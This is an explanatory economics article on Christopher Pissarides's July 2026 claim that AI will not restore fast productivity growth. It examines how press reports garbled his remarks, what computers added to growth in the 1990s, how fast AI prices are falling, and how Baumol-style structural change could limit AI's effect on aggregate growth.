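# Nobel-winning economists' doubts that AI will restore rapid growth

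## What did the economists say in July 2026?

In July 2026 Christopher Pissarides, a labour economist who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics, said that artificial intelligence (AI) will not bring back the rapid growth in productivity, or output per hour worked, that Western economies once had. He also said that AI will leave up to four in ten jobs largely untouched. Wages cannot rise much faster than productivity in the long run, and productivity growth has slowed sharply across the West in recent decades. Technology firms and governments hope that AI will speed it up again. Pissarides's remarks spread widely, and at least one news outlet wrongly presented them as the verdict of several Nobel laureates.

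### Terms, and why small differences matter

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. It can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation, and is what most news reports mean by "productivity". Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that isn't explained by more labour or more capital (machines, buildings, software). If a bakery buys a second oven and makes more bread per hour of work, its labour productivity rises, but perhaps not its TFP, since the oven may account for the whole gain. If the same bakers make more bread with the same ovens by organising their work better, both measures rise. The distinction matters for AI because heavy spending on computing equipment can raise output per hour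 even when TFP hardly changes.

A task is one of the activities that make up a job, such as writing a report or lifting a patient. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do a job's tasks or help with them. A highly exposed worker may lose the job or may get better at it, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

Economists state differences between growth rates in percentage points. A rise from 1.5% to 2.5% a year is one percentage point, although growth is then two-thirds faster. Differences that look trivial in one year become very large over a lifetime because each year's growth builds on the last. At a steady rate *g*, output per hour doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 47 years at 1.5%, 35 at 2% and 23 at 3%. Over a working life of forty years, growth of 1.5% raises output per hour by some 80%, while growth of 3% more than triples it. The disagreement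 over whether AI will add half a point or a point and a half to annual growth therefore matters greatly for how rich the next generation will be.

### The lecture and the interview

On Monday 6 July 2026 Pissarides gave a lecture in Newcastle at the annual conference of Britain's Royal Economic Society. On 7 July Bloomberg News published an interview with him, in a story that also quoted the lecture. Outlets abroad reprinted the story, including the Malaysian newspaper The Star, under the headline *AI won't bring back era of rapid growth, says Nobel Prize winner*. The Royal Economic Society's *RES news* page dates the conference 29 June to 1 July, apparently by mistake. EconBiz's *RES 2026 Annual Conference* listing gives 6 to 8 July, and the NewcastleGateshead Conference Bureau's *Royal Economic Society Annual Conference 2026 comes to Newcastle* (2026) places one of the conference's panels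 on Monday 6 July.

According to the Society, Pissarides opened the conference by examining how AI is affecting jobs, skills and workplaces, and what governments and employers should do. No text, slides or recording of the lecture appears to be public. A research programme at his own university, the London School of Economics (LSE), links only to the press story in its news entry, *AI won't bring back era of rapid growth, says Nobel Prize winner*. The main source for his words in Newcastle is therefore Bloomberg, which quoted two sentences.

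Pissarides is Regius Professor of Economics at LSE and also holds a chair at the University of Cyprus. He shared the 2010 prize equally with Peter Diamond and Dale Mortensen for "their analysis of markets with search frictions" (*Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2010*). A search friction is whatever keeps an employer and a suitable worker from finding each other immediately. The idea helps explain why so many people are out of work while so many jobs are open, a question raised in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2010* (2010).

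That is a theory of how workers and jobs meet. It does not predict how much growth a new technology will bring, so the prize alone gives little reason to trust the July forecast. His other interests are more relevant. His LSE biography lists economic growth and structural change (the movement of work from one sector of the economy to another) among his specialities. Frontier Economics, a consultancy on whose advisory council he sits, says that his recent research deals with automation, AI and employment, and that he co-founded the Institute for the Future of Work.

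### Four claims of unequal strength

Bloomberg's story contains four separate claims, and it would take quite different evidence to establish each of them.

The most modest claim came from Pissarides, who said that there is little sign so far of any productivity boost from AI. This is a reading of the statistics rather than a forecast, and later figures may confirm or overturn it.

In the remark that made headlines, he told Bloomberg that "up to 40%, or at least a big number of jobs in the UK" are not exposed to AI and so will get no productivity gains from it. Bloomberg's summary extends the figure to the United States and gives nursing and hospitality as examples. The wording is loose, since "up to 40%" is a ceiling and "a big number" isn't a specific figure, and Bloomberg names no study behind either. Jobs that aren't exposed to AI get no gains from it almost by definition, so the difficulty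 is deciding which jobs those are.

Pissarides expects some benefit from AI but doubts that it will match the "computer boom" of the 1980s and 1990s. That boom was a rise in productivity growth that economists link to computers and software, and it was strongest in the United States from about 1995 to 2004. He based his forecast on "what we know now and what we see happening", and stressed how uncertain the future of the technology is. His forecast still allows AI to add a good deal to growth, as long as it adds less than computers did.

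In Newcastle he went much further. He told the conference that it was "just not practical to talk about high productivity growth" and that people should accept that "the days of fast productivity growth are over, whatever we do". He dropped the hedges he had used in the interview, and "whatever we do" covers every policy and technology, including AI, with no end date. Bloomberg paraphrased his reason: the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance, would need huge productivity gains before the whole economy could grow as fast as optimists predict.

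Suppose that the jobs outside AI's reach produce 40% of output and gain nothing from AI. To raise growth in the whole economy by 1.5 percentage points a year, growth in the remaining 60% would have to rise by 2.5 points (1.5 divided by 0.6). That would be a large increase, but the 40% alone does not rule it out. Pissarides's conclusion also depends on how large the gains in finance and similar work can be, and on how the slow sectors' share of the economy changes as the others grow faster.

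Some of these claims could also prove wrong while others prove right. A jump in next year's productivity figures would make the remark about the present out of date but wouldn't change the 40% figure. AI might well fall short of the computer boom while another invention brought back fast growth, which would make the interview right and the lecture wrong. Bloomberg's story ends with the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who is more hopeful about AI itself and thinks it "may well ride to the rescue".

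### What Pissarides expects for jobs

In the same interview, Pissarides questioned claims by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others that AI will have far-reaching consequences for jobs. But in a lecture at Peking University on 20 March 2026, he had said that some jobs will go and most will turn into something else (Peking University, *AI Won't Take Your Job*, 2026). "If we do it properly," he added, "there isn't going to be any mass unemployment."

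In Beijing, Pissarides started from the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks and that AI affects those tasks unevenly. Factories adopted robots faster than services did because assembly work breaks down easily into separate steps. In banking, tellers lost the work of handling cash and were replaced by relationship managers, whose job is to make customers feel heard, which he thinks no machine can do convincingly. He also named three frictions that slow the adjustment: people do not know where the new openings will be, AI innovation clusters in a handful of cities such as San Jose, Boston, Beijing and Shanghai, and workers lack the necessary skills, which he considers the most serious obstacle. All three are reasons why workers and new jobs take time to find each other, the problem he studies as a search theorist.

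Pissarides has held this view for some years. He told LSE in a 2023 interview that the more he studied AI, the more optimistic he became about the labour market. *Labour markets and the future of work* (Pissarides, 2025) argued that new technologies do not threaten to end work but will require a great many workers to make a transition. His slides for an International Monetary Fund seminar, *Automation Technologies and Jobs* (Pissarides, 2025), add that workers change roles, meaning the set of tasks they perform, much more often than they change jobs. The slides also stress that there is far more choice in how to apply AI than there was with earlier technologies.

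The particular workers he has worried about have tended to be technical ones. According to The Star's *Nobel Prize winner cautions on rush into STEM after rise of AI* (2024), he warned young people against rushing into science and engineering degrees because people in some IT jobs may be building the systems that will later replace them.

Pissarides's earlier optimism about jobs is at least partly consistent with his pessimism about growth in July. In an earlier talk at CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, he predicted that health and hospitality would create more jobs as spending on them rises, according to the school's *Company, government collaboration required to prepare for workforce transition*. In July he picked out these same fields as largely beyond AI's reach. His prediction is reassuring for anyone who fears mass unemployment, but it is bad for productivity growth, because a larger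 share of the workforce would end up where AI does least to raise output per hour.

His lecture at the University of Cyprus in the spring of 2026 is harder to reconcile with what he said in Newcastle. There too he observed that AI had not yet had a significant effect on productivity, but Politis' *AI is changing work but not as we fear* reported that he did not find this surprising. He argued that the main gains from major technologies come only after firms have reorganised, trained people, invested in infrastructure and redesigned their processes, and he expected AI to follow the same course. In June he wrote in *AI的应用步伐与工作的未来* (2026) ("The pace of AI adoption and the future of work"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that uptake was slow partly because infrastructure and data were in short supply and because technical and regulatory uncertainty made firms hesitate.

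Time and money can remove most of these obstacles. If they explain why the gains are missing, then the lack of gains in July 2026 is poor evidence about the 2030s, and "whatever we do" looks too strong. Pissarides probably expects a delayed benefit smaller than that of the computer boom, which would make the two positions consistent, but he gives no figure in either report.

### How one laureate became several

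Many accounts of the July remarks mentioned only one economist. The Next Web's *AI won't restore an era of rapid growth*, for example, named only Pissarides. It noted that he is not usually a pessimist, since he had earlier suggested that AI could help bring about a four-day week.

On the evening of 7 July, the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat published Avishai Levi's article *הבינה המלאכותית היא אשליה* ("Artificial intelligence is an illusion") (Levi, 2026). The rest of the headline attributed doubts about AI's promises to "Nobel laureates", in the plural, and the line beneath it attributed a warning to "senior economists". Levi summarised what Pissarides had said, remarked that he was not alone, and cited Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who won the prize in 2024 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). The article included no new statement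 from Acemoglu, only his older estimates that AI would add about 0.55 percentage points to total productivity over a decade and that automation would be profitable for about 5% of tasks in the short run. The headline put the "illusion" phrase in quotation marks, but nobody in the article says it.

Acemoglu and Pissarides, both Nobel laureates, expect less from AI than the technology industry does. They spoke separately, and their claims differ. Acemoglu's estimate is a figure for a ten-year period, while Pissarides gave no number or time limit.

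Levi also put the 0.55 points next to a forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs of about 1.5% on average and up to 3%. Goldman's figures are annual rates, while Acemoglu's is a ten-year total, or roughly 0.055 points a year. The ratio between the two forecasts is therefore about ten times what a reader would infer from the numbers as quoted.

The 40% figure also changed in translation. *Un economist premiat cu Nobel toarnă apă rece pe marea promisiune*, on the Romanian site HotNews.ro, correctly begins with up to four in ten jobs, but its version of the quotation has "cel puțin 40%" (at least 40%), which turns Pissarides's highest figure into a minimum. The error may have arisen because he used both "up to" and "at least" in one sentence.

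## How fast was growth before, and what did computers add?

Pissarides compared AI with the computer boom and, in Newcastle, with a lost era of fast growth. The US has the longest detailed record of both. In US businesses outside farming, output per hour rose by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Growth then fell by more than half and stayed low for two decades. It picked up again between 1995 and 2004, averaging 3.2% a year, according to a chart of official data by the economist Daniel Sichel. From late 2007 to late 2019 it averaged 1.5% a year, compared with 2.1% for the whole period since 1947, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports.

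Western Europe grew even faster in the post-war decades, when it was rebuilding and catching up with American technology, but much of it missed the later boom. During the 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour rose considerably faster in the United States and Britain than in the euro area. In *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, van Ark (2026) attributes this gap to the larger role of information technology in the United States and Britain.

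British output per hour rose by roughly 2% a year in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, without the jump America saw after 1995, and by only about half a percent a year in the decade after the crisis. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, does not expect a quick recovery. In November 2025 it forecast trend growth of 0.7% for 2026, rising to 1.0% by 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). For the European Union, the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives an average of 1.2% for 2010 to 2019.

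| Economy | Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1947–73 | 2.8 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United States | 1973–79 | 1.2 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United States | 1979–90 | 1.4 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United States | 1990–95 | 1.5 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United States | 1995–2004 | 3.2 | Bureau of Labor Statistics data, charted by Sichel |
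| United States | 2007–19 | 1.5 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| European Union | 2010–19 | 1.2 | OECD |
| All OECD countries | 2010–19 | 1.3 | OECD |
| United Kingdom | 2026–30 (forecast) | 0.7 rising to 1.0 | OBR, reported by Moore |

The American rates in the table cover only businesses, while the OECD's cover whole economies, including government. For 2000 to 2007, the OECD puts American growth at 2.3% a year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 2.7% for private businesses outside farming. On the OECD's measure, American growth in the 2010s averaged less than 1.1%, slightly below the European Union's.

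These figures also make Pissarides's benchmark less clear. He spoke of the computer boom of the 1980s and 1990s, but American growth was slow until the mid-1990s and averaged only about 1.8% a year over the two decades. Growth has been faster since late 2019, at 2.1%, whatever the cause. He presumably meant the faster growth that began in the mid-1990s, which is a much harder standard to meet.

### Where computers enter the accounts

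To work out how much of the boom came from computers, economists use growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per hour into parts. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, use a version that amounts to this:

growth in output per hour = sum over types of capital of (income share × growth in that capital per hour) + (labour's income share × improvement in workers' skills) + TFP growth

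The method uses income shares as weights because it assumes competitive markets, in which a firm pays for a machine roughly what the machine adds to output. If computers account for 1.5% of all income and their number per hour worked rises by 10%, they add 0.15 percentage points to growth.

In the 1990s, American firms greatly increased the amount of computer equipment they used per hour of work, a form of what economists call capital deepening. Their stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew by 28.6% a year while hours worked grew by 1.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Byrne and colleagues put the income share of computer hardware at about 1% for 1974–95 and 1.5% for 1996–2004. Multiplying those shares by the 27-point gap between the growth rates gives a contribution of 0.3 to 0.4 of a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, excluding software and communication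 equipment.

The firms that made computers were also becoming more efficient themselves. Byrne and colleagues infer how quickly their efficiency rose from prices, since a product that keeps getting cheaper relative to everything else must be getting cheaper to make. Hardware makers accounted for only 1.1% of business output during the boom, but their prices fell by about 23% a year relative to others, so they could still add a quarter of a percentage point to growth. Some of that contribution belongs to the chip makers that supplied them.

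Firms in the rest of the economy also gained by using computers to reorganise their work. Van Ark notes that wholesalers and retailers benefited substantially from digital technology in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Growth accounting cannot isolate this gain. It is counted in the TFP of the other industries, together with the effects of better management, stronger competition and errors in the data.

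### What the American boom consisted of

*Contributions to labor productivity growth*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official decomposition, puts the boom at 1997 to 2005, slightly later than most accounts do. The three contributions are in percentage points a year and may not add up to the total because of rounding.

| Period | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From workers' skills | Total growth in output per hour, % a year |
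|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Growth was 1.6 percentage points higher in 1997–2005 than in 1981–97. Extra capital contributed 0.6 points of the increase and TFP about 1.0. In the slowdown of the 1970s, TFP growth fell from 2.0% to zero, while firms kept investing as before and capital's contribution edged up. Economists still argue about why TFP growth fell, and one proposed cause is a shift of work towards slow-growing services. AI would almost certainly have to raise TFP a lot to bring back post-war or boom-time growth, not just prompt heavy spending on data centres.

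The share of the TFP gain that came from computers is much less certain. Outside the industries that make information technology, TFP grew by 0.14% a year in 1974–95, 0.94% in 1996–2004 and 0.06% in 2005–12, according to an appendix to the study by Byrne and colleagues. Those other industries produce about 95% of business output, so their improvement accounts for roughly 0.8 of a percentage point, or half, of the acceleration from 1.6% to 3.2%. The other half came from the additional equipment, faster progress in making it and some smaller items.

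So computers directly accounted for at most about 0.8 of a percentage point of the acceleration. If they also caused all of the improvement elsewhere, the figure could be as high as 1.6. The timing suggests that they caused some of that improvement, but the accounting doesn't show how much.

Computers kept adding to growth after the boom, but less than during it. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the use and production of information technology together added 0.64 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 2004 to 2012, slightly less than in 1974–95. That was still more than a third of the total, because the contributions from other sources had fallen so much.

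### Solow's remark and the long wait

In 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize that year for his work on growth, remarked that you could see the computer revolution everywhere except in the productivity figures. Economists call this the Solow paradox. The figures took about another decade to change. Productivity growth was still only 1.1% in 1995, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*. It reached 2.1% in 1996 and 3.1% in 1998, peaked at 4.3% in 2002 and was back to 1.1% by 2006.

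Computers were conspicuous in offices in the 1980s, but they added little to growth, partly because they were a small share of what businesses owned. According to Byrne and colleagues, computer hardware was worth about 2% of a year's business output in 1974–95, while buildings, vehicles and other machinery were worth more than 230%. Oliner and Sichel argued in 1994 that such a small stock could not have contributed much, however fast it improved. The stock then grew very quickly as prices fell. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, shows that chip prices began falling much faster in 1994 and 1995, just before the boom.

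The rest of the explanation, which Pissarides gave in his Cyprus lecture, is that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Older technologies took even longer. Thomas Edison first lit a home with electricity in 1882, but electricity didn't reach 90% of American homes until the late 1940s, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, an article from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank.

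This history is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the lack of measured gains from AI so far. It does not show that AI will succeed, since a technology that never produces gains would look the same in its early years. Gains can also come in more than one wave. Electrification brought roughly a decade of fast growth, then a slowdown, then another pickup, and in 2013 Byrne and colleagues thought computers might follow the same course. Their baseline forecast was growth of 1.8% a year, with about 2.5% in a more hopeful scenario. Neither had happened by 2019.

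### Are AI prices falling faster than computer prices did?

Falling prices drove the computer boom, and they are one of the few measures on which AI and computers can already be compared. *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and colleagues, estimates how fast AI is getting cheaper after adjusting for improvements in quality.

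They collected the launch prices of 21 models that leading AI companies released between March 2023 and March 2026. Developers pay for these models by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $45 per million tokens at launch, averaging the prices for text going in and text coming out, and by March 2026 a leading model cost about $21. Posted prices trended down by 24.5% a year. But the newer models are far more capable, so the team divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Adjusted this way, prices fell by 38.5% a year.

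Computer prices fell relative to other prices by about 19% a year over 1974–95 and about 23% a year over 1996–2004, according to Byrne and colleagues. AI seems to be getting cheaper at least as fast. Haskel (2026) compares the two more cautiously in *Our AI work*, saying that AI prices are falling by about 30% a year, much as hardware prices did in the 1990s and 2000s.

The estimate is fragile, though. It rests on three years of data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14% a year to one of 56%, which includes the rates for computers. Dividing by a capability score is also questionable, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. The index sets one 2024 model at about 130 and a 2025 model at 150. If its designers had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same progress would look several times larger. Even if one accepts the scale, the correction seems too big. At the rates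 of improvement that Bontadini and colleagues cite, scores rose by only about 30% over the three years, which would bring $21 down to about $16, but they report $8. Simply dividing by the score would make the annual fall about 31%, close to Haskel's round number.

Falling prices alone don't produce growth, as the 1980s showed. A cheaper input raises productivity roughly in proportion to its share of costs. If AI services made up 1% of the economy's costs, a price fall of 38.5% a year would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at $72 billion in 2025, less than 0.1% of world output and a far smaller share than computers had when Solow made his remark. As an illustration only, they project about $1.9 trillion by 2035, which would give AI about the same share of the economy as computer hardware had during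 the boom.

### How much would AI have to add?

"Rapid growth" has no official definition, but the historical record suggests some thresholds. If growth without AI would be 1.5% a year, as it was in 2007–19, AI would have to add 0.6 percentage points to return American growth to its long-run average, 1.3 points to match the post-war decades and 1.7 points to match the boom. Each of these figures would be 0.6 points lower if the 2.1% growth recorded since late 2019 would continue without AI.

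Britain would need a larger increase. Returning from the OBR's trend of 0.7–1.0% to the roughly 2% of the years before the financial crisis would take another 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points a year, on top of whatever the OBR already assumes about AI. Matching the American boom would take well over 2 points. The European Union, starting from 1.2%, would need about 0.8 points to reach 2% and about 2.0 points to match the American boom.

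It would therefore take faster growth to refute what Pissarides told the conference in Newcastle than to cast doubt on the forecast in his interview. If AI added 0.8 of a percentage point to American growth, it would match the largest direct contribution that the accounts show for computers during the boom, and the interview forecast would begin to look doubtful. But added to the 2007–19 rate, that would bring growth to only 2.3% a year, too slow to refute the Newcastle statement.

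## Why would the sectors AI does not reach hold back the whole economy?

If AI makes bankers and programmers far more productive but does nothing for nurses and waiters, the economy still gains. But those gains may add less to overall growth each year as spending and jobs shift towards work that has not become more productive. Economists call this drag on growth the Baumol effect, after the American economist William Baumol.

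Pissarides co-wrote a growth model built on the same mechanism. Press accounts of his July remarks mention neither Baumol nor the model, so linking them to the Newcastle lecture is an inference, though a reasonable one because it fits the reason Bloomberg reported, that the exposed sectors would need huge gains.

### Baumol's argument

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. Manufacturing is in the fast group. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how much labour went into it, so the maker can keep cutting the hours. In the slow group, the customer pays for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work to perform, and neither critics nor audiences would welcome fewer players. Teaching is similar, because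 people judge a school partly by how few pupils each teacher has.

Baumol then assumed that output per worker grows at a steady rate *r* in the fast sector and not at all in the slow one. Wages are the same in both, since workers would otherwise leave the worse-paid sector, and they rise in line with the fast sector's productivity. In the fast sector, the extra output pays for the higher wage, so the labour cost per unit stays the same. The slow sector must match the wage to keep its staff but gets no more output in return. Its cost per unit therefore rises at the rate *r* without limit, so concert tickets get more expensive as factories become more productive.

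What happens next depends on the customers. If they buy much less as the price rises, the slow activity shrinks to a luxury trade or disappears, as Baumol thought had happened to hand-worked furniture and the running of stately homes. But people may go on buying because they need the service, because they are getting richer or because the government subsidises it. Suppose they buy the two sectors' products in fixed proportions. The fast sector then needs fewer workers each year to produce its part, and those it releases move to the slow sector. Growth in the whole economy, with a constant workforce, is

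*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*))

where *K* is the number of workers in the slow sector for each worker in the fast sector at the start, and *t* is the number of years since then. The denominator keeps growing, so overall growth falls towards zero even though the fast sector never slows down.

Baumol believed that an activity's technology largely determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly, and he put retailing in the slow group. Thirty years later, American retailers were among the firms that gained most visibly from computers. Baumol also pointed out that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. So a sector that looks out of AI's reach can still start to improve, or it can lose customers to a product that does.

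### Pissarides's own version

Rachel Ngai and Pissarides, both then at LSE, generalised the argument in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (2007). Their model allows for any number of sectors, each with its own rate of TFP growth, and includes the capital that Baumol left out. It also replaces fixed proportions with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one product with another when relative prices change.

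With an elasticity of zero, people buy goods in fixed proportions whatever the prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of nursing reduces the relative quantity people buy by about 5%, so they spend a larger share of their money on it. At one, the fall in quantity cancels the rise in price, and spending shares do not change. Above one, spending shifts towards whatever is getting cheaper.

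In the model, a sector's relative price rises by as much as its TFP growth falls short of the other sector's. Workers follow the spending. For any two sectors that make only consumer goods or services, Ngai and Pissarides derive

growth of employment in A relative to B = (1 − elasticity) × (TFP growth in B − TFP growth in A)

If TFP grows two percentage points a year faster in banking than in nursing and the elasticity is 0.5, employment in nursing grows 1% a year relative to employment in banking. As long as the elasticity is below one, workers keep shifting until nearly everyone who produces for consumers works in the sector with the slowest TFP growth. Some workers remain elsewhere to make capital goods and the materials and services that other firms use.

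The assumption of an elasticity below one has some support. Ngai and Pissarides cite international comparisons in which the quantities of services people buy, relative to goods, vary much less than the amounts they spend on them, as would happen with a low elasticity. They also acknowledge that the shift to services could occur because people want relatively more of them as they become richer. Their model leaves out this effect, which would make the drag worse. If richer households want more care and restaurant meals whatever the price, work will move into those sectors even with an elasticity of one.

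The argument is strongest for things people buy for themselves, which include most nursing and hospitality, the examples in Bloomberg's story. It is weaker for services that businesses buy. When a manufacturer hires accountants, any improvement in accounting lowers the manufacturer's costs and adds to its own gains. A shift of workers into business services can therefore raise overall growth if those services improve at least a little.

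### A worked example

Suppose AI does nothing for 40% of the economy, and that this part also has 40% of the workers and no productivity growth from any source. The 60% exposed to AI must then grow by 5% a year for the whole economy to grow by 3%.

The Baumol effect comes in as the two parts' shares change. With workers free to move, the rule is

new ratio of exposed to unexposed share = old ratio × (relative productivity)^(elasticity − 1)

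where relative productivity is how far output per worker in the exposed part has risen compared with the unexposed part. After 20 years of 5% growth, it has risen by a factor of 1.05^20, or about 2.65. The ratio of the shares starts at 60/40, or 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 1.5 × 2.65^(−0.5), which is 0.92. The exposed part then makes up 48% of the economy, and its 5% growth adds only 2.4 points to the total.

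| Elasticity of substitution | Exposed share after 20 years | Overall growth by then, % a year | Rise in output per worker over the 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1.8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 2.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 3.0 | 80% |

Baumol considered the case with an elasticity of zero, and his formula gives the same 1.8%. To keep the whole economy growing at 3% in the twentieth year, the exposed part would have to grow by 6.3% a year with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 8.3% with an elasticity of zero. These growth rates may be what Pissarides meant by huge gains.

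The drag takes a long time to build up, however, so if the exposed part really could grow by 5% a year for a generation, the economy would grow quickly for much of that time. Even with an elasticity of zero, growth would average about 2.4% a year over the first two decades, and with 0.5 about 2.7%. Either would be much faster than anything Britain has seen since the financial crisis. Another 20 years of 5% growth in the exposed part would bring the overall rate down to 0.9% with an elasticity of zero and 1.8% with 0.5.

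The assumption that productivity in the other 40% does not grow is also severe. Hospitals and hotels can improve without AI, through better drugs, equipment or management. If productivity in these sectors rose by 1% a year, the exposed part would need growth of 4.3% rather than 5% to bring total growth to 3%.

However, most of the gains may go to sectors that make up much less than 60% of the economy. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, OECD, 2025) estimates that AI could speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in the five most exposed sectors (finance, information technology services, telecoms, publishing and media, and professional services), compared with roughly 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Those five sectors produce about 23% of output in Britain and a quarter in the United States. To raise British growth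 by 1.5 percentage points on their own, they would have to increase their annual productivity growth by about 6.5 points, compared with 2.5 points if 60% of the economy contributed.

### Why Pissarides's model shows steady growth

Baumol concluded that growth would gradually disappear. Ngai and Pissarides called that claim controversial, and in their own model the economy grows at a constant rate even as workers gradually move into the sector with the slowest productivity growth.

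They get this result because they include capital and because they measure output in units of manufactured goods, the sector that makes the economy's machines. Output per head, measured this way, grows at

TFP growth in making capital goods / (1 − capital's share of income)

If total factor productivity (TFP) in making capital goods rises by 2% a year and capital earns a third of all income, output per head, measured in manufactured goods, grows by 3% a year. TFP growth in sectors that make only consumer products does not affect this rate. If one of those sectors improves faster, its prices fall and some of its workers move to other sectors, but total output grows at the same rate. The result also requires a technical condition on how willing households are to postpone consumption.

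How fast a sector's output appears to grow depends largely on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a worker can make 5% more machines each year but can care for no more patients than before. A day's nursing is then worth 5% more machines each year. Measured in machines, nurses' output therefore rises by 5% a year, even though they care for the same number of patients.

National statisticians measure GDP growth by tracking the quantity of each product and weighting its growth by its share of spending. Many use the Fisher index, which compares two years at the earlier year's prices and again at the later year's, then takes the geometric average of the two results. Nurses who treat the same number of patients as the year before add no growth to such an index, so growth in the total slows as nursing takes a larger share of spending.

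*Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2019) shows that when consumers shift from goods to services, the same economy can grow at a constant rate measured in investment goods and still slow down on the Fisher index. Post-war American growth slowed on the Fisher index but showed no lasting slowdown when measured in investment goods. GDP grew 1.03 percentage points a year faster by the investment-goods measure.

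The index is the better measure for judging Pissarides's forecast. The productivity statistics use this kind of index, and Duernecker and colleagues prove that, under a common assumption about preferences, it approximates the change in people's welfare. Households want care and meals as well as machines, and a patient benefits little when a nurse's time becomes worth more computers.

Capital still makes the outlook better than the one Baumol described. In the two-sector model that Duernecker and colleagues use, firms that serve consumers also buy machines that keep improving. Even if these firms' own technology never advanced, their output would grow at capital's share of income times the rate of progress in making capital goods. With a share of one third and progress of 3% a year, their output would grow 1% a year, so growth slows but does not stop.

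This also changes which uses of AI matter most. An AI system that only makes retail banking cheaper helps bank customers, but its effect on growth shrinks as banking's share of spending falls. One that speeds up machine design, software development or construction makes capital goods cheaper for every sector, including hospitals and hotels. Pissarides's reported remarks dealt with finance and similar services and did not discuss this effect.

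### How large has the drag been?

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in 2018, studied American industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006). He found that prices rose and output fell in technologically stagnant industries, relative to other industries. Outside manufacturing, the industries with the most technological progress tended to have slower growth in jobs and hours. The stagnant industries' share of the economy grew over the second half of the twentieth century, which lowered overall productivity growth.

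Buyers cut back on the products that became relatively expensive, which is inconsistent with an elasticity of zero. But the stagnant industries still took a growing share of the economy, which suggests that the elasticity is below one or that people's taste for services grows with their income.

CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown* estimates that the shift between sectors accounts for a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth between two post-war periods. Growth fell by 0.9 percentage points. It would have fallen by 0.6 points if every sector had kept its 1947 share of the economy and its actual growth rate. Slower growth within sectors accounts for the other two thirds, so the Baumol effect is not the main reason fast growth ended in America.

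The drag from slow-growing sectors need not continue at its past rate. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2016), in *Unbalanced Growth Slowdown*, built a model that reproduces the post-war American pattern and found, to their surprise, that it predicts only limited further losses. In a working paper on the European Union, however, Duernecker reports that the move into services since the 1970s has strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries and may continue to do so, because services with stagnant productivity have expanded so much there. Pissarides spoke about Western economies in general, but on this evidence his argument fits continental Europe better than the United States.

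These forecasts are based on the sectors' past growth rates. AI could weaken the drag by speeding up growth in services that used to grow slowly, or it could widen the gap between office work and personal care. VoxEU's *Should AI stay or should AI go* raises the second possibility. AI affects knowledge-intensive, highly productive sectors most, and if it pushes their workers into less productive ones, the result would resemble a new form of Baumol's disease.

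### Would it help to keep workers where AI is?

Standard growth accounts split growth in output per worker into growth within each sector and a reallocation term for workers who change sectors. The reallocation term tends to be negative, which seems to imply that an economy should try to stop workers from leaving the sectors where productivity grows fastest.

In their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove that, at least in a competitive economy, output grows more when workers can move to the slow sector than when they have to stay put. The usual split suggests otherwise because it leaves out changes in relative prices. If the workers stay, the fast sector produces even more of what is already abundant, and its price has to fall further for people to buy the extra output. The sector's share of the economy then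 shrinks more than if the workers had left.

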